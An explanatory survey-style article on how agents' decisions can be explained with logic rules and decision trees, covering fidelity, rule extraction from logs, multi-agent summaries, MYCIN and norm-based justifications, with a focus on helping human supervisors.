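# Explaining agent decisions with rules and decision trees

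## What is a logic explanation of an agent's decision?

A logic explanation is an account of why an agent acts as it does, written in statements that are either true or false and combined with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Examples range in size from "The robot stopped because a person was near" to a decision tree that covers every move of a game-playing program.

An agent is any system that observes a situation and repeatedly chooses actions in it, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays video games, or a language model that books travel. The state is the situation as the agent observes it, and the policy maps states to actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes a policy as π(s) = a when each state leads to one fixed action, and as π(a|s) when the policy gives each action a probability. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by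 trial and error from a numerical reward, the policy is often a neural network, and a person who inspects its weights learns almost nothing about what the agent will do. This is a problem for the supervisor, the person who must understand, approve, correct or stop the agent.

### What a supervisor wants an explanation for

The most basic use of an explanation is to predict what the agent will do. For example, a nurse who shares a corridor with a robot needs to know whether it will brake. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses a three-level scale of situation awareness: perceiving the state of the world, comprehending the agent's current decision, and projecting what the agent will do next. Projection is the most demanding level, because a true and clear explanation of the robot's current decision can still leave the nurse unable to predict its next one.

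Approval comes before the action, and it works only at the level of detail the supervisor sees. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in a low-level detail, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, and if the agent asks after an irreversible step, the user is notified but has no control. Fault-finding usually comes after something has gone wrong, when somebody wants to know which part of the policy to change. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their own policies and answer questions about them, so that non-experts can diagnose faults.

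People can also oversee an agent by intervening while it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing before deployment cannot replace this, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to an agent built for flexible use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that the overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. An explanation can help only with the first condition, since even a perfect decision tree does not give the overseer a way to stop the agent.

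European law now requires much the same. Under the human-oversight clause of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it and halt it. The clause refers to "interpretation tools and methods" without prescribing any, so rules and trees are one option among several. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new deadline for the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

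### One policy in several notations

Suppose a delivery robot carries medicines along hospital corridors. Its sensors produce a lot of data, but its decisions depend on two predicates, or yes-or-no statements about the state: "person near" and "path blocked". Together these allow four situations. The robot stops if a person is near. If no one is near, it waits when the path is blocked and moves when it is clear.

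| Person near | Path blocked | Action |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | stop |
| yes | no | stop |
| no | yes | wait |
| no | no | move |

This table is already a complete explanation, and with two predicates it is a good one. But each additional predicate doubles the number of rows, so a table with twenty predicates has more than a million. Rules and trees are ways of compressing the table.

They need three connectives. "A AND B" is true when both parts are true, "A OR B" when at least one is (both will do), and "NOT A" when A is false. With these, the policy becomes three separate rule statements:

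- If person near, then stop.
- If path blocked AND NOT person near, then wait.
- If NOT person near AND NOT path blocked, then move.

Each statement is true by itself, and a reader may take them in any order. A rule list puts the same policy more briefly by fixing the order:

1. If person near, stop.
2. Otherwise, if path blocked, wait.
3. Otherwise, move.

The rules are brief, but their meaning depends on their order. On its own, "If path blocked, wait" is false, because it gives the wrong action whenever somebody is standing in the way. Swapping the first two lines would make the robot wait where it originally would have stopped.

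*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule list of this kind to control an agent that plays Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine surfaces if oxygen is low or all divers are aboard; otherwise it fights if an enemy is close; otherwise it rescues a diver if one is available; otherwise it fights. The paper's formal definition requires that no two rules apply in the same state, so that every choice traces back to a single rule. In the code, the order of the lines ensures this.

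A decision tree arranges the predicates as branching tests with an action at each end, or leaf. Here is the robot's policy as a tree that begins with the person:

```
person near?
    yes: stop
    no:  path blocked?
             yes: wait
             no:  move
```

And here it is as a tree that begins with the path:

```
path blocked?
    yes: person near?
             yes: stop
             no:  wait
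    no:  person near?
             yes: stop
             no:  move
```

Both trees give the same action in each of the four situations. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent and finds that equivalence is common. On a dataset about rearrest after prison, about 12,800 small trees came close to the best achievable score, but they computed only about 2,100 different functions.

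The order of the tests matters to a supervisor. The tree that tests the path first suggests that a blocked path affects whether the agent stops, but it doesn't. If the path sensor fails while a person is near, someone following that tree gets stuck at the first test, even though both branches lead to "stop".

The remedy McTavish and colleagues propose is to throw the order away. Every route from the top of a tree to a leaf is an AND of test results. Joining all the routes to the same action with OR gives a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF: an OR of ANDs. From the tree that begins with the path, the formula for "stop" is

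(path blocked AND person near) OR (NOT path blocked AND person near).

The state of the path makes no difference here, so the formula simplifies to "person near", which is also the formula from the other tree. The same procedure can also produce conditions that are not obvious from either tree. For example, the robot stands still, whether stopping or waiting, when "person near OR (path blocked AND NOT person near)", which simplifies to "person near OR path blocked".

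Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, prove that the method McTavish and colleagues use to minimize a formula can need time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the tree. They also show that two trees can be compared without this step, in time that grows only polynomially. One simple check is to pair each leaf of one tree with each leaf of the other and look for a state that reaches both leaves and gets two different actions. The robot's trees have twelve pairs of leaves, and no such state exists for any of them.

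### Native or post hoc, global or local

So far, the robot has actually run on its rules. Such rules are native, meaning that the text the supervisor reads is the policy itself. The robot could instead run on a neural network, a black box, and an engineer could afterwards fit a tree or a set of rules to its behaviour. That explanation is post hoc, and the fitted model is a surrogate. Saulières's survey of more than 250 papers lists twelve works that learn a policy directly as rules and only two that fit rules to an opaque policy. For decision trees, surrogates are more common, with seventeen works compared with ten for native trees.

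An agent can also make decisions with rules in one layer and with an opaque model in the next. In the Seaquest program, rules pick a skill, such as surfacing, and a neural network then works the controls. The rules are the actual reason the submarine surfaces, but they don't explain how it steers on the way up.

A looser kind of account belongs in neither group. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call it justification, meaning an argument for why the user should accept a decision, whether or not it has any connection with how the agent reached it. A display that reads "Stopped for your safety" might be a justification. It may reassure the nurse, but it would read the same if the robot had stopped because of a flat battery.

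Explanations are also commonly divided by scope, and *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining learned agents through their past trajectories, uses this division too. A global explanation covers the whole policy, as the robot's rule list does. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the robot stopped just now because a person was near. Native rules provide local explanations with almost no extra work, since the supervisor only has to follow the route that the current state takes. A local surrogate approximates the policy around one state and may be wrong everywhere else. Someone approving the robot for a new ward needs the global explanation, while someone answering an alarm will probably want the local one first, but cannot work out from it what the robot does at a closed door.

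### Fidelity, accuracy and ease of reading

With a post hoc explanation the supervisor has to ask how often it gives the action that the agent in fact takes. That share is its fidelity. For an explanation g, a policy π and a distribution μ over states,

$$F_\mu(g,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[\mathbf{1}\{g(s)=\pi(s)\}\big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 when the explanation and the policy agree on the action in state s and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages it over states drawn from μ. In practice, one counts the agreements in a sample of cases, as *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) does to score its surrogate trees. Native rules have, by construction, a fidelity of 1 for the layer they govern.

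A definition of fidelity should include the distribution of states over which it is measured, as Burger's (2026) explicitly does in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Consider a poor surrogate for the delivery robot, "If path blocked, wait; otherwise, move." It disagrees with the robot exactly when a person is near, so its fidelity is one minus the share of states with a person near. For the same robot and surrogate, fidelity is 98% on a night shift, when people are near in 2% of states, and 60% during visiting hours, when people are near in 40%. The 98% score doesn't show that the missing rule is the safety rule. Burger measured a similar difference in an experiment with artificial data, where the average squared gap between surrogate and model was 0.109 close to the cases the surrogates were meant to explain and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood.

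Agents make the choice of μ harder because their actions determine which states come next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes the states the black box meets, the states the surrogate would meet if it were in control, and states somebody selects because they matter. A robot controlled by the poor surrogate would not brake for people, and would soon reach situations the real robot never enters. For a supervisor who watches the real robot, the states that robot meets are the natural default, with a separate score for the dangerous ones.

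Fidelity is an explanation's agreement with the agent, which is different from accuracy, or being right about the world. Suppose the robot's sensors miss a child behind a trolley. The robot moves, and the explanation reads "no person near, path not blocked, so move". This explanation is completely faithful even though the robot is wrong. The supervisor needs such an explanation to find the fault, because it identifies the predicate that failed.

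In a task made of many successive decisions, there is often no list of correct actions to check against, so Bewley notes that the nearest equivalent to accuracy is the total reward a policy earns. A tree that matches the original agent more faithfully does not always perform better. In earlier driving experiments that Bewley cites, the largest trees matched the original driver in more than 99.9% of test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley concludes that researchers must decide whether they want a tree to replace the black box or to explain it. A replacement should perform well regardless of its fidelity, while an explanation should be faithful, and driving better than the agent counts against it because this may conceal the agent's weaknesses.

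A faithful explanation can still be unreadable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in reasonable time. Lipton allows this to depend on either the size of the whole model or the work needed for a single decision. For a supervisor, simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the agent. This requires both readability and fidelity, since a nurse may follow the poor surrogate correctly and still step in front of a robot, expecting it to move. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) states that there is no standard way to measure simulatability, and uses the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

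Tests with people take time and money, so most researchers measure the size of the explanation instead. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) gives the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule as the usual measures. For trees, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts leaves, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits depth, the largest number of tests between the top of the tree and a leaf. The counts for the delivery robot are as follows.

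| Form of the same policy | Rules or leaves | Conditions or tests written down | Checks before "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule statements | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Rule list | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree that begins with the person | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree that begins with the path | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both trees have a depth of 2, so depth doesn't distinguish them. The rule list looks shortest, but to understand its last line, a reader has to keep in mind the two earlier conditions, which the separate statements spell out. The counts describe one way of writing a policy, and the same policy can be written in several ways.

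Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object to counting a tree's nodes alone, because a person working out one action follows only one route through the tree. They rewrite every policy as step-by-step code and measure the code's size and the time it takes to produce one action, which correspond to Lipton's two versions. These measures are also stand-ins for human understanding. Lipton warns that a long rule list or a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and experiments are needed to find out how well people read them. Emunds and colleagues report that their Seaquest list needs 3 checks per decision, against 23.56 for an earlier agent whose 16 rules choose each movement. The 3 checks cover only the choice of skill, and they left testing with human readers for future work.

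## How can an agent summarise its behaviour in a few rule statements?

The delivery robot's rule statements were easy to write because its policy fits in a table of four rows. A trained neural network has no such table, so Hayes and Shah build one by observing the agent. Their system logs what the agent does, gathers the situations where it usually takes a given action, and looks for the shortest description of those situations in terms people understand. The agent never consults the resulting rules, so they are post hoc, and the method hardly depends on the type of controller. Hayes and Shah used it on hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning (which keeps its learned values in a table) and deep reinforcement learning. Their tasks were delivery, pole balancing and part inspection.

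### From a log to a sentence

People first have to write the vocabulary. A communicable predicate is one with a phrase for each outcome, such as "a person is near" and "no person is near".

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021), a master's thesis written with Ericsson, applied the method to a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's neural network receives 17 numbers, 12 of which are distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and picks one of 12 factors by which to scale the robot's speed. Iucci described the robot's state with six predicates. Three give the zone of the nearest obstacle: critical (up to about 30 cm away), warning (up to about 62 cm) or safe. The other three give the robot's speed as slow, medium or fast. Iucci grouped the 12 factors into four actions: stop, slow down, keep the same speed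 and speed up.

The question "When do you stop?" then takes six steps to answer:

1. Record the state and the action at every step while the robot drives.
2. Build a behavioural model from the log. This means translating each state into predicates, then counting how often the robot takes each action under each combination and which combination comes next.
3. Collect the combinations in which "stop" is the most frequent action. Iucci's trained robot has three: an obstacle in the critical zone at slow, medium or fast speed. The other six combinations are the non-target states.
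4. Write the collected region in disjunctive normal form, with one AND, or clause, for each combination.
5. Shorten the formula with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for finding the smallest equivalent formula.
6. Put the phrases that belong to the remaining predicates into a sentence template.

The output is "I stop when the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone."

Hayes and Shah illustrate the fifth step with two predicates, C1 and C2. Suppose the agent takes an action in the region

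(C1 AND NOT C2) OR (NOT C1 AND NOT C2).

The two clauses differ only in C1, so they merge into "NOT C2", just as the state of the path dropped out of the delivery robot's formula for "stop". The algorithm repeats such mergers until it cannot shorten any clause further, then picks the smallest set of the resulting clauses that covers the whole region. For the warehouse robot, the speed drops out.

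### Three questions and a limit on length

"When do you do X?" is one of three questions the system can answer. To answer "What will you do when Y?", it reverses the search, finding the logged states in which Y holds and reporting the actions the agent takes there. If Y is "the path is blocked", the system reports two actions for the delivery robot, which stops when a person is near and waits otherwise.

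For "Why didn't you do X?", the system compares the current state with the states in which the agent usually does X and reports the difference. Suppose the delivery robot's path is clear but a person is standing near the robot, and a nurse asks why it didn't move. The template gives "I didn't move because a person is near. I move when no person is near and the path is not blocked."

The second sentence of that answer is important. If a person is near and the path is also blocked, either fact is enough to distinguish this state from those in which the robot moves, so a minimal answer mentions only one. A nurse who reads just "because the path is blocked" may clear the path and find that the robot still doesn't move.

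Even the shortest formula for a region can be too long to read. Hayes and Shah therefore cap the number of clauses, and when a formula exceeds the cap, the system replies that the behaviour is too complex to summarise. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues still list how to communicate complex policies among the field's open questions.

Instead of refusing, the agent can give a short description that is partly wrong. The description can overstate, by covering a state in which the agent does something else (a false positive), or understate, by leaving out a state in which the agent takes the action (a false negative). The delivery robot stands still when "person near OR path blocked", which takes two clauses. With a cap of one clause, "I stand still when a person is near" would be an understatement, because the robot also stands still when its path is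 blocked.

Which error is worse depends on the action. A rule that overstates when a robot will stop may lead a nurse to step in front of it while it keeps moving, whereas a rule that understates this only makes the nurse more careful than necessary.

### What the most frequent action hides

When an agent has four actions to choose from, the most frequent action in a state can account for little more than a quarter of the decisions. For example, a supervisor who reads Iucci's rule "I stop when the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" would not suspect that the robot stopped in only 46% of the 9,019 logged decisions across the three critical-zone states, and sped up in 15%.

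The other rules fit even less well. With an obstacle in the warning zone, "slow down" is the most frequent action at every speed, but it accounts for only 31% of decisions, compared with 27% for "speed up". Across all nine states, the most frequent action matches the robot's choice in 18,456 of 52,233 decisions, a fidelity of 35%. The error comes from the third step, which replaces the range of actions taken in each state with the most frequent one. Quine-McCluskey adds no error here, since it reproduces exactly the list of states it receives.

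Part of that spread may come from the log, which mixes earlier and later versions of the policy because Iucci collected it while the robot was still learning. Part probably comes from the predicates. Iucci left out the obstacle's direction to keep the number of states manageable, so an obstacle straight ahead and one off to the side count as the same state, even though the network can distinguish them. In either case, printing the percentage next to each rule would warn the supervisor.

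The rules were still useful for finding faults. Iucci compared them with what a sensible robot ought to do, and most of them matched. In one that didn't, a slow robot with no obstacle nearby kept its speed when it should have sped up. A version of the robot with only 1,000 training iterations did much worse. Stopping was not its most frequent action in any state, so "When do you stop?" had no answer, and at high speed with an obstacle in the critical zone its most frequent action was to speed up. An engineer could spot both faults without looking at the network. But the better-trained robot also sped up in about 15% of its decisions in that state, and its rules don't show this.

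### Choosing the predicates

The method can describe behaviour only with the predicates people give it. If no predicate distinguishes a child from a trolley, the rules cannot include that difference, however much it affects the agent. People also choose the thresholds. Iucci set the boundary of the critical zone at 29.5 cm, and a different boundary would have changed the counts and possibly the rules. A decision tree fitted to the same log could at least learn its thresholds from the data.

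The phrases also have to match the tests, and the method cannot check that they do. Iucci's printed example of a predicate pairs the phrase about an obstacle in the critical zone with a test for whether the robot's speed is "Fast". This is presumably a mistake in the text, but the same mistake in running code would produce fluent but false explanations. Tabrez (2024), in *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, acknowledges that current policy explanation methods need extensive hand engineering for each domain and are sensitive to changes in the environment.

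### The cost of exact minimisation

A richer vocabulary would reduce the first problem but would soon make the search for the shortest formula impractical. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) puts the method's worst-case complexity on the order of 3ⁿ/ln n for n yes-or-no variables. Going from 10 variables to 20 multiplies this by about 45,000.

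Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, report that Quine-McCluskey takes 60 to 120 seconds with 10 predicates. Their own method chose from nearly 10,000 candidate predicates in under 50 seconds. It treats the choice of words as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each predicate is either in the message or out of it:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_j c_j x_j + L\sum_k\sum_j v_{kj}x_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j u_{ij}x_j\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

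Here x_j is 1 if predicate j goes into the message, and c_j is its weight, for example the length of its phrase. The constraint requires the message to cover every state i that the listener must know about, where u_ij is 1 if predicate j is true in state i. The second sum counts overlaps with the states on the path the listener should take, and the large number L gives each overlap a heavy penalty. Covering any other state by mistake adds no penalty.

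This freedom accounts for much of the speed. In one example, a robot has to guide a person out of a burning building where only part of the central hallway is on fire. No combination of predicates picks out exactly the burning part, so an exact method finds no solution. The integer program returns the message that the central hallway is on fire, which overstates the danger but still sends the person the right way.

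Overstatement is harmless there because the message is only meant to change the listener's route. A supervisor, however, may later need to know about precisely the states that the program was allowed to get wrong. The running-time comparison is therefore between an exact description and an approximate one.

### Combinations that the log never contained

Some overstatement can occur even with exact minimisation. Boggess and colleagues give the algorithm two lists of observed states, those in which the agents take the action and those in which they don't. If a combination of predicates is on neither list, the algorithm counts it as a yes or a no, whichever makes the formula shorter.

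The number of free combinations can be very large. In one example, three robots with six predicates each give 18 variables and so 262,144 combinations, but the model of the robots' behaviour contains only 63 states. Many of the other combinations are impossible, such as a robot that is both slow and fast, and filling these in does no harm. The risk comes from filling in combinations that are possible but rare.

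Suppose somebody logs the delivery robot only on quiet nights, when a person is never near while the path is blocked. The log has only three of the four situations. The shortest rule for stopping is "person near", which is correct. The shortest rule for waiting is "path blocked", because the algorithm can include the missing fourth situation. Both rules match every entry in the log. But on the first busy day, a person stands beside a blocked path, and the two rules give different actions. The robot stops, as it always would have, so the rule for waiting is false.

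A system could avoid this by treating every unobserved combination as a no, but this would make the rules longer. It could instead keep the short rule and warn that the log contains no case with a person near a blocked path.

### Contrastive explanations of a route

The rules so far describe when an agent takes an action, but not why that action is better than the alternatives. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) adds such reasons to a robot's planned route. It starts from the observation in social science that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

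Their method first decides which moves deserve a sentence. For each action a available in state s, it computes the value the robot can expect afterwards,

$$\omega(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,\rho_{s'},$$

where δ is the probability that the action leads to state s′ and ρ is the value of that state, for example the expected distance to the destination. A state is critical if its best and worst actions differ by more than a threshold that the user sets. At square 10 of their example map, moving east gives an expected remaining distance of about 5.7 squares, and moving south about 9.7. The gap of 4 makes the square critical.

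The method then gives up to two reasons for the move. One is the move's effect on the outcome, which Chen and colleagues call responsibility: "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route." The other, constrictiveness, concerns how many choices the move leaves open later. Moving east leaves four options at later critical squares, compared with two for moving south, so the robot can also justify going east because that route is more flexible.

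Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them routes on three maps, each with seven versions of the explanation, from none to one that combined every element. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. Adding either reason to a single move raised understanding ratings, but only the reason about the shortest route clearly raised trust.

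Leaving out the unimportant moves, however, lowered participants' understanding and trust compared with a plain list of every move, although they spent less time on the selective version. When they chose between the two, 57.7% preferred the full list and 26.3% the selective version. The explanation that combined everything took less time than the full list but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did not improve understanding. The study measured how well people felt they understood and did not ask them to predict the robot's next move.

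### Summaries of a whole team

Feng's group at the University of Virginia and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University then extended the approach to teams of agents, and tested whether people could answer questions about what the agents would do. Teams are harder to explain because one agent's action may depend on what another is doing. In the search-and-rescue task that Boggess and colleagues used in 2022, a drone can rescue a victim only together with a ground robot. A direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method produced a rule that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot doesn't detect the fire, or doesn't detect the obstacle. This rule includes the fire and the obstacle, which are irrelevant, and omits the drone's need for a partner.

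The improved method fixes this by using knowledge about the task. Before minimising, it keeps only the robots and predicates relevant to the action in question, and it counts a state as a rescue only if a full set of partners takes part. It is also much faster. With four robots, the direct adaptation had not produced an answer to a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds. But someone has to write down who must cooperate with whom, which adds to the hand engineering.

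In a study with 116 participants, people answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the direct adaptation. The team's most probable course of action was shown either as a chart of who does which task in which order or as an animation. People answered 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation, but on most scales they did not rate the chart higher.

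A user can also ask "why not" about a whole plan. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), by the same three researchers, the user proposes an alternative plan and the system explains every point where the plan would fail. The earlier method they compared it with stopped at the first failure, so a user who fixed that one had to ask again.

All this assumes one joint policy for the whole team. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider robots that each follow their own policy, see only their surroundings and share no clock, so it may be impossible to establish the order of two tasks. Their method therefore draws a Hasse diagram, a graph with an arrow from one task to another only where the order is certain. It goes through each robot's list of completed tasks, adds a node for each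 new task and draws an arrow from the robot's previous task. If two robots share a task, it puts both names on the same node. Finally, it deletes every arrow that a longer path already implies.

Suppose robot 4 completes task A and then joins robot 2 for task C, while robot 1 completes task B alone. There is an arrow from A to C, but B has no connection to either. To answer "When do robots 2 and 4 do C?", the method treats tasks whose order relative to C is certain as firm conditions and the others as possible conditions. It then runs Quine-McCluskey as before to produce the answer that A must be complete and B may need to be. Including B is perhaps too cautious, because it could have nothing to do with C.

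The diagrams average 8 nodes for nine robots with seven tasks, compared with 534 for an earlier kind of summary that draws a separate graph for each robot. This comparison favours the new method because each diagram covers a single run, while the larger graphs cover 100. All 100 runs in this setting produced different diagrams, with 800 nodes in total. The interface in the user study showed the three most frequent plans, but three plans would cover only 3 of these 100 runs.

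The answers to "when" questions also vary in length. For nine search-and-rescue robots, the new method's answer has 9 firm conditions and 2 possible ones. An adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method, which explains each robot separately and pools the results, gives 54 conditions. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, however, the new method gives 153 possible conditions and no firm ones. The adaptation gives 267, but even 153 are too many for anyone to use in supervising the robots.

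Boggess and colleagues ran two small studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on the diagrams and 3.1 with the separate graphs. Although they learned their scores before rating the summaries, they rated the diagram-based ones higher only for completeness.

In the second study, 21 participants used the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict what the robots would do. They did better with the new explanations on all three, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. The study's design probably accounts for some of the difference. In an example question from the extended version, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether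 a robot would succeed in a rescue. The competing explanations list no possible conditions, so they gave participants little reason to choose "Maybe".

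## How can an agent be built to decide by readable rules?

Rules drawn from a log can be wrong about situations missing from the log. An agent that runs on written rules avoids this problem, because the supervisor can read the rules that produce its actions. People can write such rules by hand, or a learning algorithm can search for them.

### MYCIN and the missing reasons

Researchers at Stanford University developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. They wrote its several hundred rules with medical experts. According to one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is Bacteroides. The experts chose each rule's number to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion.

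MYCIN reasoned backwards from a possible conclusion, such as that an organism was Bacteroides. It looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions, which could require further rules. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the physician for the answer. The physician could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying. If the question was whether the organism could grow without oxygen, the display showed that MYCIN had already established that the organism was a gram-negative rod, and that a "yes" would point to Bacteroides. The physician could also use HOW to name a conclusion and see the rules that had led to it.

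Both answers were completely faithful, since MYCIN only had to replay its own steps. But William Clancey, who built a tutoring program on MYCIN's rules, found that the answers were not enough for teaching. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to growing bone and discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this reason, so nobody had put the reason into the program, and neither WHY nor HOW could display it. A physician who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance if no other drug would save the child.

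Clancey also found knowledge hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule about meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child drinks, but it looks just like a condition included for medical reasons. The delivery robot's tree that begins with the path is misleading in a similar way.

### Norms and penalties

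Later systems can at least compare an action with its alternatives. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, although the robot can afford only one of them. It follows two norms, or standards of behaviour: never leave the shop with an unpaid item, and leave with everything the owner wants. The researchers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and F ("eventually") to the usual connectives:

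$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave}\wedge\text{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\text{bought}(o))$$

$$\langle o\rangle.\ \mathbf{F}\,(\text{leave}\wedge\text{holding}(o))$$

The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean AND and NOT. The prefix ⟨o⟩ makes the robot count violations item by item, so stealing two items is worse than stealing one. The norm against stealing has higher priority, and no gain on the other norm can make up for breaking it.

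| Plan | Unpaid items taken | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and take the glasses unpaid | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot minimises the middle column first and uses the last column only to break ties, so it buys one item. To answer a "why" question, it constructs a plan in which the fact in question would be false and compares that plan's violations with those of its actual plan. If the owner asks why it didn't leave with everything, it answers that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the owner asks why it bought the glasses, it answers that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules, so the owner learns that the choice was arbitrary.

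Kasenberg and colleagues showed 89 people five transcripts each. Participants reported understanding how the robot makes decisions better when they read these explanations than when they read literal translations of the formulas or brief statements that didn't describe the other plan. Trust was clearly higher only in comparison with the literal translations. The study did not test whether participants could predict the robot's decisions. The method also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, which is rarely true for a robot outside a simulation.

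*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies a similar comparison to a program that schedules nurses. The program uses Answer Set Programming, a logic-programming language in which the programmer states conditions and a solver looks for solutions that satisfy them. Breaking any of twenty norms adds penalty points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift with one nurse instead of three adds 7. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. To explain a decision, the program rules it out, solves the problem again and lists the norms that the new schedule breaks. For example, a nurse named Zelda has one Saturday off because working that day would go against her preference for having Saturdays off.

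The quality of such an explanation depends on the search for an alternative. When a user asked why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February, the solver could not finish, so the program stopped it after five seconds and used the latest schedule found. In that schedule, a third nurse loses her preferred shift. The explanation nevertheless states that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search cannot establish. A note warns that other schedules may break different norms, but does not mention that another schedule might break no norms.

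In a survey, 9 of 12 people said each explanation made sense on first reading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's schedule and five about Howard's, but with so few participants this difference could easily be due to chance.

### One log for several readers

A complete trace can be too technical for the person who needs it. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that turns the log of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent into sentences at three levels, for developers, software designers and end users. A BDI agent stores facts about its surroundings as beliefs, its objectives as desires or goals, and the plans it is carrying out as intentions. The framework also links each event in the log to the events that caused it.

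Their example is a household robot that brings its owner beer up to a daily limit. When the robot refuses a request, the developer gets an account with 12 entries, including reasoning cycles and internal function calls. The designer reads that an intention had to handle a failed goal with a plan named "too_much_beer". The owner would read that the robot could not bring the beer because of the daily limit. The prototype produces only the developer's and designer's accounts, because the owner's requires someone to supply knowledge about the household.

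The robot's printed code sets the limit at 10 beers, but the robot refuses only when its owner has already had more than 10, so it will deliver an eleventh. Yet according to its refusal message, the Department of Health does not allow more than 10. The condition is a native rule, but the message is text that a programmer typed beside it. Even an agent that runs on rules can therefore give a false explanation if people write the explanation separately.

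### Training a tree with gradients

Writing rules by hand requires already knowing what the agent should do. In reinforcement learning the agent has to discover this, and a neural network is trained to do this with gradients. The training algorithm calculates how the expected reward would change if each parameter changed slightly, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that increases it.

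Decision trees don't fit gradient-based training. Suppose a tree tests whether the nearest obstacle is within 30 cm. If the obstacle is at 20 cm, moving the threshold to 30.1 cm changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the algorithm which way to adjust the threshold. If the obstacle is exactly at the threshold, the answer jumps between "no" and "yes", and no gradient exists. The choice of which feature to test is also discrete, so it can't be adjusted gradually.

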